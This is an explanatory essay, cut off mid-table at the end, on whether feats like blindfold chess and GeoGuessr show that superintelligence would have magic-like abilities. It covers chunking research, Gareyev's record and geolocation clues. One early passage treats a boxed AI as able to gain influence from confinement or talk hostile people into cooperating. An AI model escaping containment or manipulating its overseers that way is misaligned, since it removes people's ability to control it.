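# Do exceptional human feats show that intelligence yields magic-like capabilities, or only domain-specific expertise?

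## What is the argument from exceptional human feats?

The argument from exceptional human feats is part of the debate over how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become. Its proponents point to people who do things that look impossible, such as playing chess without seeing the board or naming a country from a photograph of its pavement. They reason that if human intelligence can do this, a far more intelligent machine could do things that people today would call magic. Critics answer that the feats come from long practice in one narrow field, or from money and allies, and show little about intelligence itself.

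The machine in question is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the idea "sci-fi-esque" and places its believers in "corners of Silicon Valley". Other doubters grant that very capable AI may arrive but dispute how much it would change. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats their question of whether AI is normal as the fundamental one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He grants that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", since physical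 and practical limits constrain even a very smart system, but finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

### Five people and a low threshold

Expertium (2025), in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For ‘Magic’ Is Pretty Low*, recalls a sceptical commenter who argued that because intelligence is not magic, a superintelligent AI could do nothing too weird, and the world should expect business as usual. Expertium agrees that no amount of intelligence overrides the laws of physics, but replies that people's threshold for calling something "magic" is much lower than that. The essay gives five examples of humans who already meet it.

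Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street-level photograph was taken. In one video, he correctly places a picture of plain blue sky in Indonesia and a stretch of pavement in Jordan. The Mexican trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire while in prison. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows on every building. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at once while blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the telephone, without seeing their faces.

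These descriptions are Expertium's, and each condenses a longer story. Two of the five matter most for AI safety. Some people have proposed keeping a superintelligence in a "box", meaning that it could communicate with the world only through text chat. Guzmán's case is supposed to show that a person can still have influence while confined, and Voss's case that talk alone can quickly make a hostile person cooperative. Expertium adds that anyone surprised by these cases should expect a superintelligent AI to surprise them more.

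The five share a magic-like capability, meaning an ability within the laws of physics that an ordinary observer would have judged impossible. Whether a feat qualifies therefore depends on both what the performer can do and how well the audience can guess what is doable. Chess masters and beginners, for example, would classify the same performance differently.

### The chimp and the helicopter

A related argument compares species instead of people. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander presents it as a dispute between "speculators" and "sober people". The sober people object that many of the things forecast for superintelligence, such as building nanomachines from simple components, may be physically impossible. The speculators reply with the example of a chimpanzee that has climbed a tree to escape humans and feels safe because it could never predict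 arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. They ask which strategies are as far beyond human foresight as helicopters are beyond the chimp's.

Sceptics have a reasonable reply, which is that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-time gain. Humans have limited intelligence but possibly unlimited imagination. Nobody can build a starship, yet anybody can tell a story about one, and if a much smarter being built one, people would recognise it as the sort of thing they expected such a being to build. On this view, there may be no technology left that is as inconceivable to humans as a helicopter is to chimps. The remaining technologies would be ones that humans can imagine but cannot yet build, and some may never be built.

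Davidmanheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, makes nearly the same distinction using board games. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far above human level, still plays in a way that humans can follow. Superintelligence might likewise be far stronger than humans in every domain but still understandable, or it might reach levels that humans cannot understand at all. Davidmanheim is unsure whether the most famous move by AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, was beyond human understanding or just a new style that experts could learn to understand.

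All five of Expertium's examples are starships in this sense, because spectators understand the goal and are astonished by the degree of skill. Someone who has never played GeoGuessr still knows what it would mean to name the country, and can check the answer. The human feats involve reaching familiar goals with unbelievable skill, while the chimp example involves methods that nobody foresaw. They therefore support claims of different strength, which writers on AI risk often conflate.

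Alexander tried to find out which kind he was dealing with by asking o3, an OpenAI model, where some deliberately unhelpful photographs were taken. The results impressed him and also "slightly" calmed his nerves, because the model seemed to use cues that humans can follow, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky. But he did not entirely trust this reassurance, because he suspected that any feat may seem like "simple pattern-matching" once it has happened.

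### The argument step by step

Expertium offers the feats as a prompt to the imagination and does not set out premises. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some people do things that ordinary observers would have judged impossible.
2. They do these things by intelligence.
3. Future AI systems will have far more intelligence than those people have.
4. Therefore such systems will do more things that we would judge impossible, and some of those things will be dangerous.

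The main rival to the second premise is domain-specific expertise, which means high skill in one field that rests on knowledge and habits built up in that field. Psychologists who study how people acquire such skill focus largely on deliberate practice, which targets particular weaknesses and comes with feedback. A chess player who drills the endgames she keeps losing, with a coach to correct her errors, is practicing deliberately in a way that someone playing casual games is not. These psychologists also study transfer, the carrying over of skill from one task to another. Near transfer is to a similar task, as from one card game to the next, and far transfer is to a dissimilar one, as from chess to running a business. If the feats rest on expertise that hardly transfers, then the word "intelligence" in the second premise may refer to something narrower.

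Each step answers to different evidence:

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. People do what looks impossible | What exactly do blindfold chess players, GeoGuessr experts, hostage negotiators and imprisoned crime bosses do, and how? |
| 2. They do it by intelligence | Do those methods rely on intelligence, practice or resources? Does an exceptional skill require exceptional intelligence? Does mastery of one field carry over to another? |
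| 3. AI will have far more of it | Can one AI system hold many expert skills at once? |
| 4. So AI will do more, some of it dangerous | Do the most intelligent people gain the most power? Where does more intelligence stop helping? What can a few striking cases establish about danger? |

The word "more" in the third premise is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is poorly defined and does not lie on a single scale, especially when comparing species, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the same objection would prove that no machine can be larger than a human. People can argue about whether height, weight or volume determines if a forty-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, there may be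 no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either creature without knowing that. This reply seems right about extreme cases, but it leaves open what exactly Mozart has more of.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion also assumes that more intelligence keeps producing more feats. Amodei treats this as a question about the marginal returns to intelligence on each task. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots.

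### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Most of the argument's problems come from its second premise, because "intelligence" has at least three meanings in this debate, and whether the premise is true depends on which one is meant.

The narrowest definition of intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, trace the modern tests to Alfred Binet, whose 1905 version had thirty short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a single factor, g, to capture this correlation. IQ scores are stable over a person's life and predict academic performance fairly well. Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests", which Legg and Hutter consider less facetious than it sounds.

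The g factor can be compared to physical fitness. If researchers tested a large group of people on sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses this comparison to argue that such a factor is general only across the things humans do, since even a very fit person is not equipped for the surface of Venus.

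An IQ score is also a ranking. Test makers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15, so a score shows where a person stands within a human population. Alexander's speculators talk of somebody "800 IQ points too dumb" to see a solution. Taken literally, that is a gap of more than fifty standard deviations, which nobody could measure in any population. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale for machines for this reason.

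The second meaning comes from Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. In his formal model, an intelligent system produces "skill programs", which are frozen snapshots of what it can do at one task. Intelligence belongs to the process that produces these programs, and skill is only the output. The distinction matters because a developer can increase skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data without making the system more intelligent on this definition. OpenAI Five, a system from the late 2010s, played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top professionals. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public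 release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore interprets human feats differently from those of machines. When a human plays chess superbly, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to use a general ability to learn it. From a chess program, we can infer the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concludes that there is "no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is itself learning many new tasks. The writer Pamela McCorduck had complained that critics change the standard for thinking and say "that's not thinking" every time a computer masters something. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which took place in the researchers who wrote the chess program, with the program they produced.

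Not everyone accepts the definition as complete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that learning efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the series of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's paper, is built so tightly around one class of puzzle that it may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. The paper also points out that a system can beat an educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks and still score near the bottom on novel reasoning, so whether the system counts as intelligent depends on the definition.

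In its loosest sense, "intelligence" means whatever achieves goals. This sense comes from Legg and Hutter's definition, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) groups with other accounts that stress adaptation. In conversation, people often drop the "wide range of environments", so persuading a guard, memorising a skyline and commanding a cartel all count as intelligence because they all work. Legg and Hutter would disagree, because they attribute the ability to deal with a difficult problem immediately to experience and reserve "intelligence" for learning and adapting as fast as the problem allows.

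Suppose a chess player scores exactly 100 on an IQ test and, after twenty years of daily work, can play ten opponents blindfold. Whether intelligence explains this feat depends on the definition. If intelligence means test scores, it doesn't, because the player's score is average and something else must set the player apart. If it means efficient learning, the answer depends on how long other people take to learn the same skill. If others could reach the same level in five years from the same starting point, the feat is evidence of twenty years' work more than of unusual intelligence, although Chollet would still credit the player with the general learning ability that any human needs to master chess. If intelligence is whatever achieves goals, then it does explain the feat, but it would equally explain success by any other method, including bribing an opponent.

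*The Futility of Intelligence*, a critique of writing about AI risk, proposes detecting the last case by deleting the word "intelligence" from a claim, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the claim loses content. Under the loosest meaning, "The player wins ten blindfold games by intelligence" loses nothing, because "by intelligence" only repeats that the player wins. Under the other two meanings, it loses a checkable claim about a test score or a rate of learning. Whichever meaning makes the second premise true must also be used in the third, which claims that machines will have far more of the same thing.

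## How do chess masters play without seeing the board?

In blindfold chess, a player hears the opponent's moves, replies aloud and never sees the board. The opponent usually has an ordinary board, and a helper makes the blindfold player's moves on it. Both sides use chess notation, which names each square by a letter for its column (a to h) and a number for its row (1 to 8). Most chess masters can play one game like this. Playing many games at once, switching from board to board, is much harder. One of Expertium's five examples is Magnus Carlsen playing ten opponents this way, but the record is much higher.

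### Forty-eight boards

On 3 December 2016, the grandmaster Timur Gareyev began 48 simultaneous blindfold games at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, while pedalling an exercise bike. He won 35, drew seven and lost six, according to Doggers in *Timur Gareyev Plays Record 48 Games Blindfolded*. The event took about 19 hours, including half an hour outside for a fire alarm. Miguel Najdorf had played 45 games in São Paulo in 1947, and Marc Lang 46 in Germany in 2011.

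Guinness World Records' *Most simultaneous blindfolded chess games (total games)* still lists Gareyev's 48 games as the record. János Flesch claimed 52 in Budapest in 1960, but ChessBase's *48 blindfold boards* reports that the conditions soon cast doubt on his claim, and that he had apparently been free to consult the written record of the moves. Dimitrije Bjelica claimed 56 in 1997, but his opponents were nurses attending a congress, and by his own account none of them had a chess rating.

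Gareyev's opponents were also weaker than the headline suggests. Chess ratings rise and fall with a player's results. American masters have at least 2200, and Gareyev's international rating was about 2620. In *Timur Gareyev and Blindfold Chess*, John Knott, who wrote a history of blindfold chess with the psychologist Eliot Hearst, found ratings for 36 of the opponents, with an average of 1565, and estimated an average of 1474 for all 48. The lowest rating was 328. One opponent lost three pieces in the first eight moves. Knott still accepts the record, but would rather see blindfold players face ten or twelve strong opponents than ever larger crowds of weak ones.

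US Chess, the national federation, reported that after about five hours one opponent asked the organisers to check a device wired to Gareyev's back. It was a transmitter for the video broadcast. The opponent later said he had not really suspected Gareyev of getting outside help, "because sometimes he would make really bad moves against bad players".

Knott notes that each new record brought predictions that nobody would ever beat it, even in 1782, when François-André Philidor played two blindfold games at once, drawing one and losing the other. The increase from two games to 48 is good evidence for the first step of the argument from feats, that people do things observers would have judged impossible, but it is also evidence that observers are poor judges of what is possible.

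### From thirty pieces to one pattern

The leading explanation starts with chunks, familiar patterns stored in long-term memory that a player recognises as single units. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that chess masters have learned a huge number of chunks, each a small group of pieces that often occur together, with links to useful moves and plans. Campitelli and Gobet, in *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, apply a later version of this theory to blindfold play, in which chunks that a player meets very often grow into larger ones called templates. A template has a fixed core and slots, which the player can fill with new details in about a quarter of a second each. The theory also includes a "mind's eye", a temporary mental workspace that preserves the layout of the board and lets the player try out moves.

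In the Sicilian Defence, White opens by moving a pawn to e4 and Black answers with a pawn to c5. In Campitelli and Gobet's account, a master has a template for the starting position, which is linked to the move e4 and to a second template for the position after that move. The second template is linked to c5 and to a third template, for the position after that. A master who hears the two moves can follow these existing links and has almost nothing to work out.

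Now suppose that the game continues into a well-known line of the Sicilian, the Dragon: 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 Nf6 5.Nc3 g6 6.Be3 Bg7 7.f3 0-0 8.Qd2 Nc6. Thirty pieces remain on the board. A beginner would have to remember thirty separate facts, each pairing a piece with a square. An experienced player could cover the same board with four groups:

| Group | Pieces in it |
|---|---|
| Black's castled king and its defenders | King g8, rook f8, bishop g7, knight f6, pawns f7, g6, h7 |
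| The rest of Black's pieces | Queen d8, rook a8, bishop c8, knight c6, pawns a7, b7, d6, e7 |
| White's attacking set-up | Queen d2, bishop e3, knights c3 and d4, pawns e4, f3 |
| White's pieces still at home | King e1, rooks a1 and h1, bishop f1, pawns a2, b2, c2, g2, h2 |

These groups are only an example, since players divide positions into chunks differently. Someone who plays the Dragon regularly could remember all thirty pieces as a single template, with slots for details that tend to vary, such as where White's bishop on f1 will go. If White now plays that bishop to c4, the player changes one slot. For ten such games, the player would remember ten templates with a few details each, instead of about 300 separate pieces.

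When the blindfold player comes back to a board, the theory describes roughly this sequence:

1. The player hears the opponent's move and updates the position in the mind's eye.
2. The new position automatically activates chunks and templates in long-term memory.
3. These suggest moves and plans.
4. The player tries a suggested move in the mind's eye, and the imagined position activates further patterns, which suggest likely replies.
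5. The player announces a move, stores the change in the template and goes on to the next board.

Recognition and calculation are therefore parts of one process. Fernand Gobet built a computer model of it called SEARCH. When the model has 150,000 chunks, a number meant to approximate a grandmaster's, templates generate 62% of the moves in its search, smaller chunks generate 23%, and general rules of thumb generate 15%. Nobody knows how many chunks a real grandmaster has. *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 50,000 to 1.8 million.

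The theory also fits blindfold players' surprising report that the opening moves are the hardest part of a large display. Each early position is easy to remember, but many of the games look alike, so players can easily mix them up. Gareyev took the black pieces on half the boards and chose strange openings partly to make the games more distinct. For the first few rounds, his opponents called out their own moves so that he could link a voice to each game.

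He had also trained with a "memory palace", a technique in which people place vivid images in the rooms of an imagined building. He used Princess Diana for a game that began with d4 and Elvis for one that began with e4. But in Inverse's *Blindfold Chess King Reveals His Memory Tricks*, he said he gave up the full system on the morning of the event because it was too complicated, and made up a loose story for each game instead. On board 13, for instance, he might play something risky because the number sounded unlucky.

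### Brief glimpses and shuffled boards

The evidence for chunks comes mostly from ordinary chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud about a position. Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that world-class players found the promising moves much sooner than weaker experts did, though they did not consider many more moves. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Strong players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look.

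Chase and Simon tested whether this was simply good memory. They showed players positions from real games and positions with the pieces shuffled at random. The masters' large advantage on real positions mostly disappeared on the shuffled ones, as we should expect if they were recognising familiar patterns. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces back. Pieces placed in quick succession counted as one chunk, and a longer pause marked the start of the next.

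Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, identified chunks without relying on timing. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them consecutively on two separate attempts. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Among the rated players, those with higher ratings tended to have larger chunks. But one participant's group of six pieces was a single chunk by this method and three chunks by the older, timing-based method, so any precise figure for chunk size depends partly on how researchers measure it.

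Masters have some advantage even with shuffled boards, though people often retell the result as if they had none. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 55 experiments in which people of different skill tried to recall scrambled material from their own field, including chess and other games, music, programming and sport. The experts did better in 49 of them.

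In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, and for games alone it was 0.42. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the overall figure to 0.29, so the advantage remains but is moderate. Sala and Gobet attribute it to the few familiar patterns that a shuffled board still contains by chance, since someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them. The advantage counts against theories in which experts only take in a position as a whole, because a shuffled position has no meaningful whole.

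### What blindfold players have in mind

Most blindfold players say they do not see a detailed picture of the board. In 1893 the psychologist Alfred Binet sent a questionnaire to well-known players and found that the best of them did not picture the colour or style of the pieces. Alexander Alekhine, a later world champion whom Knott considers the greatest blindfold player, said that he saw only "a very indistinct surface" and knew where the pawns were without seeing them.

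In *Chess as a Behavioral Model for Cognitive Skill Research*, Mechner (2010) notes that the fourteen or so champions quoted in Hearst and Knott's book give much the same description. He concludes that they have no mental image and that the feeling of "seeing" a position is an illusion produced by recalling many separate concepts about it.

Experiments support the players but not quite all of Mechner's conclusion. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma and his colleague Virpi Kalakoski presented games one move at a time and found that replacing the pieces with plain dots hardly affected how well players remembered the positions, so the pieces' appearance matters little. But Saariluoma also found that players did worse when a second task used their visual and spatial memory, at least while they were first taking in a game. Verbal memory played little part. This suggests that blindfold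 players remember where the pieces are and how they relate to each other, but with little visual detail.

*Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (Saariluoma and Kalakoski, 1998) found that players remembered the parts of the board that mattered to the game much better than the parts that did not. Gareyev has similarly said that he thinks mainly about the active pieces and does not keep every piece in mind all the time.

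Saariluoma's best-known experiment tested whether masters need chess knowledge to follow a game they can't see. He dictated real games, random sequences of legal moves, and random sequences that could break the rules. Masters remembered the first two kinds almost perfectly, but did far worse on the third. Every game starts from the same familiar position, and legal moves change it slowly even when they are random, so recognisable patterns survive for quite a while, whereas illegal moves destroy them much faster.

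Something similar happened to Gareyev on board 18 in Las Vegas, against an opponent rated 632. He attacked her knight with a pawn, and she left the knight where it was. By the time he returned to that game, he assumed she had moved it, as almost any experienced player would have. He lost track of the position, announced several illegal moves and eventually resigned. His memory of the position relied partly on inferring what a sensible player would do, so a beginner's mistake led him to remember it wrongly.

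Campitelli and Gobet tested how well players of different strength can follow games without seeing the board. Eight masters and eight good club players watched two games on a screen that showed only the current move, in alternating stretches, until each side had made 25 moves. The two groups recalled the positions equally well after five moves each, when the positions were still familiar, but the masters did better after that. When asked to reproduce the complete games, the masters got 86% of the moves right, while the club players, whom most people would also consider chess experts, got 41%.

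In some trials the researchers filled the screen with irrelevant pieces. These didn't affect recall if they stayed the same, but recall fell by about 15 percentage points when they changed during the game. When players made mistakes in this second experiment, they seldom confused the two games, and much more often put a piece on a square it had occupied earlier in the same game. We should expect this error from someone who has the right template but has failed to update a slot.

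### How much does seeing the board help?

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst studied this question using games from six editions of a Monaco tournament in which elite grandmasters played both rapid and blindfold games. They compared these with slower, classical games between the same players. They used a strong chess program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice.

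| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold, at about rapid speed | Under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

The difference between rapid and blindfold games was not statistically reliable. If the measured difference is real, playing without seeing the board added less than one blunder per 1,000 moves for these players, while losing most of their thinking time added nearly two.

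Chabris and Hearst took the increase in blunders from classical to rapid games as a sign that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet thought the same figures supported the opposite view. Players had less than a sixth of the time in rapid games but made only 36.5% more blunders, and he argued that the increase should have been larger if strong play depended mainly on calculating many moves ahead. Both sides agree that masters recognise patterns and calculate, but they disagree about which contributes more. The blunder counts cannot settle this because neither theory had predicted how large the increase would be.

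Gobet also argues that the grandmasters may have played more cautiously when they could not see the board, which would hide some of the effect of playing blindfolded. He adds that the program caught only gross mistakes, although games at this level are often lost through small errors that add up, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders. I would therefore not rely on the exact size of the gap. But if these players depended on seeing the pieces, they should have played far worse without them, and they did not. This holds for one game at a time. The Rissman Lab (2016), a UCLA psychology laboratory that studied Gareyev, notes that even most chess experts would quickly confuse the boards if they tried to follow dozens.

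### Ordinary memories

Jesse Rissman's team at UCLA gave the blindfold champion Gareyev long strings of numbers and letters to memorise. He did not perform exceptionally well, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Inside the brain of a man who can play and win most* reported. This suggests that his skill does not come simply from an extraordinary memory, which should also have helped him with material unrelated to chess.

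Alekhine had taken similar tests in Geneva in 1925. *Studying Alekhine's Memory and Blindfold Chess Imagery* (Hearst, 2009) describes how the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède tested his memory for words, geometrical shapes and objects, and found it no better than an average person's. Claparède then put twelve chess pieces on random squares and let Alekhine look for fifteen seconds. Alekhine rebuilt the position exactly, while Claparède and two assistants placed only three or four pieces correctly. This is another example of the advantage on random positions that Sala and Gobet found. Alekhine may also have had time to learn a new chunk, which by their account takes eight to ten seconds.

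Two people are too few to show what blindfold players are like in general. Both results also come from brief reports without detailed scores, and the tests covered only a few kinds of memory. The American master Harry Pillsbury, by contrast, did very well on several memory tasks outside chess, although Hearst and Knott believe he had spent a lot of time learning memory techniques. Still, Gareyev and Alekhine show that a person can be among the best blindfold players in the world without an outstanding memory for words or digits. Their results are not evidence either way about intelligence, because memorising a list is only a small part of what intelligence tests measure. How strongly chess skill correlates with intelligence is a separate question.

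The UCLA team also scanned Gareyev's brain at rest. Networks that deal with inner thoughts and networks that process the surroundings were more strongly connected in him than in any of the chess novices, and the strength of this connection ranked near the top among the chess experts. Because he had played chess since the age of six, a scan in adulthood cannot show whether he was born with this trait or developed it through practice, although the newspaper took it to mean that he was predisposed to excel. By the age of ten he was studying chess for four to six hours a day. He gave his first public blindfold display in 2012, against four boys rated about 1200, and played several thousand blindfold games in the years that followed.

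### A difficulty that computers do not have

Blindfold chess is impressive only because of human limits. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, they confuse similar things, and they get tired. Players get around the first limit with chunks and templates, and the second with odd openings and invented stories. Gobet also points out that humans, unlike computers, cannot make up for missing knowledge by searching enormous numbers of positions, so they have to rely on learned patterns.

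A conventional chess program has none of these problems. It stores each position as data and calculates from that data, so turning off the screen does not change how it plays. At one byte per square, 48 positions take up about three kilobytes, and the program does not get tired and mix them up. Blindfold chess is therefore hard only because of human limits. A computer that plays 48 games this way shows only that it can play chess, but Gareyev's 48 games show how far a person can stretch those limits with practice.

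## How do GeoGuessr experts recognise a place from one picture?

A computer can easily remember a chessboard, but until quite recently, working out where a photograph was taken was hard for computers as well as people. GeoGuessr, the game Trevor Rainbolt plays, therefore allows a fairer comparison between human experts and AI. The Swedish software engineer Anton Wallén created it in 2013. The game shows the player a random location in Google Street View, a collection of panoramas taken by camera cars on the world's roads, and the player clicks on a map to guess where it is. Under the usual competition rules, players have 40 to 60 seconds and may turn, zoom in and move along the road. A harder version gives them one fixed view.

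### How a guess becomes a score

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but players and researchers have reconstructed it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, give it as follows for the world map:

S = 5000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location, and 14,917 km is the length of the map's diagonal. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves with every 1,034 km of error.

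A guess 70 km away scores 5,000 × exp(−10 × 70 / 14,917), or about 4,771 points. A guess 207 km away, about three times as far, scores 4,352, which is only about 420 points fewer. But a player who guesses San Francisco when the answer is New York gets 313. Players therefore need to get the country right before they try to find the town.

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) tested AI models on 1,602 Street View images, against a human benchmark with an average error of 5,633 km. A guess that far off would earn about 115 points in GeoGuessr. Viewers who often guess the wrong continent themselves will naturally find an expert's guesses uncanny.

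### Rainbolt's clips and Rainbolt's practice

*Whereabouts?* (Browning, 2022) describes Rainbolt looking at an ordinary stretch of highway and trees and clicking on a spot in the southern Philippines, less than 11 miles from the correct location. Shown another road through woods, he first suggested Switzerland, then correctly settled on Japan. In some videos he sees the picture for a tenth of a second, pixelated, or in black and white. In others he wears a blindfold while somebody describes the scene.

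Rainbolt's famous clips show a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we notice only some cases, usually the striking ones. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, his most viral videos are of his impressive feats, and the tenth-of-a-second run drew more than 14 million views in two months. Someone who knows him only from these clips has seen his best moments and can't tell how often he misses. Expertium's examples of the blue sky and the pavement likewise come from a single eight-minute video.

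People who follow the competitions provide better evidence. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one strong player wrote that Rainbolt is not the best in the world but is arguably the best at blurry landscapes with little information. The player added that he does well, without dominating, in a daily competition that includes most of the top players. Another commenter preferred the French player Blinky under the standard rules. These opinions are informal, but they are based on many rounds that nobody chose to impress viewers. They suggest that the skill in the clips is real and that quite a few other people have it.

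Rainbolt credits practice. "I don't think I'm some genius," he told Browning, comparing himself to a magician, who finds the trick easy. According to The Spinoff's *Where in the world is Trevor Rainbolt?* (2023), he grew up in a small Arkansas town with no interest in geography. After discovering the game during the pandemic, he watched others play every day for months and studied players' guides. He then played every night after work and from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. at weekends, and his social life suffered.

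We can't tell from his account how much talent also mattered, because it leaves out anyone who put in the same hours and stayed mediocre. But he did have a good way to learn, because the game reveals the right answer after every guess and the guides taught him what other players had taken years to discover.

Some of Rainbolt's feats also rely less on recognition than they seem to. One follower sent him a photograph of their late father outside a restaurant and asked where it was taken. Rainbolt noticed a Greek-looking house and a breakwater, and used the sun to work out which way the camera faced. He searched hundreds of Greek ports without success before finding the right one in Cyprus.

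### Roads first, then plants and soil

Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, told Georgia Tech (2026), where he is a master's student, that he starts with roads and electricity poles because they are often the same throughout a country. He then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to narrow down the region.

Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, had Casapu and two other top players write down their reasons for 500 Street View scenes. The players cited infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. Their clues vary a lot in strength:

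| Clue | Where it points |
|---|---|
| Concrete road, and electricity poles with a single insulator | The Philippines |
| Yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge | Panama |
| Long dashes along the outer edge of the road | Norway (Sweden uses short ones) |
| Short roadside posts with a vertical reflector and a black cap | Austria and the former Yugoslav countries |
| Dark red-orange soil, once the player knows the country is Australia | Western Australia, though sometimes other parts |
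| Dry climate | A large part of the world |

Players also use clues that come from Street View rather than the place itself. They learn what the Street View car looks like in different countries, how good the camera was, and which roads Google has covered. Russia is especially hard because similar buildings and vegetation extend over a huge area. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that when a picture is from Russia, professionals usually look at the car's antenna first. These clues don't help with photographs from outside Street View, such as holiday pictures.

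Some of the knowledge is hard to put into words. Rainbolt has said he probably couldn't explain why a patch of soil looks Nigerian to him. He may recognise landscapes much as chess masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which would help explain how he can identify a place after seeing a picture for a tenth of a second.

### From a hundred countries to one

Experts can identify a country even when no single clue is decisive. One of Casapu's pictures showed a house with white walls and a red hipped roof, which suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which fits northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, and Casapu correctly chose Galicia.

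The strength of each clue can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue in one country divided by the probability of seeing it in another. Suppose that the picture could come from any of 100 countries, all equally likely at first. The following ratios are invented, and each compares Spain or Portugal with a typical country among the other 98:

- The house is 20 times as likely in Spain, and 20 times as likely in Portugal.
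- The trees are 10 times as likely in Spain, and 10 times as likely in Portugal.
- The signposts are 10 times as likely in Spain, but no more likely in Portugal than elsewhere.

Every country starts with a weight of 1, and each clue multiplies that weight by its ratio. Spain's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the countries' weights.

| Evidence so far | Spain | Portugal | Other 98 countries together | Probability of Spain |
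|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% |
| House | 20 | 20 | 98 | 14% |
| House and trees | 200 | 200 | 98 | 40% |
| House, trees and signposts | 2,000 | 200 | 98 | 87% |

No single clue would have raised the probability of Spain above 15%. A fourth clue that favoured Spain by ten to one over everywhere else would raise it above 98%. The signposts matter mainly because they distinguish Spain from Portugal, which the house and the trees could not do, however strong they were as evidence.

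This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent within each country. If houses like this one usually stand near eucalyptus trees, a player who has already seen the house learns less from the trees. The starting weights should also differ, because Street View covers some countries much more thoroughly than others. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten guessed that 90% of the rounds that look like one valley in Tucumán, Argentina, are in Peru or Bolivia. That figure is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome across all cases of a kind. A player who relies on it will usually be right, but will misplace the rounds that are in Tucumán.

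### Experts and models compared

In 2008 James Hays, now a professor at Georgia Tech, introduced an algorithm that estimated a location from a single image. In 2023 the developers of PIGEON, a system built for this task, claimed that it outperformed the best GeoGuessr players. Recent studies mostly test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Hays says these models are surprisingly good at the task even without special training.

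For GeoRC, Casapu and the other two players, Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, wrote 800 explanations, or "reasoning chains". All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. The table shows how often each player and some of the models named the right country, and how closely their explanations agreed with an expert's.

| Player or model | Correct country | Explanation score (out of 100) |
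|---|---|---|
| Casapu | 97.3% | 56.7 (average for the three players) |
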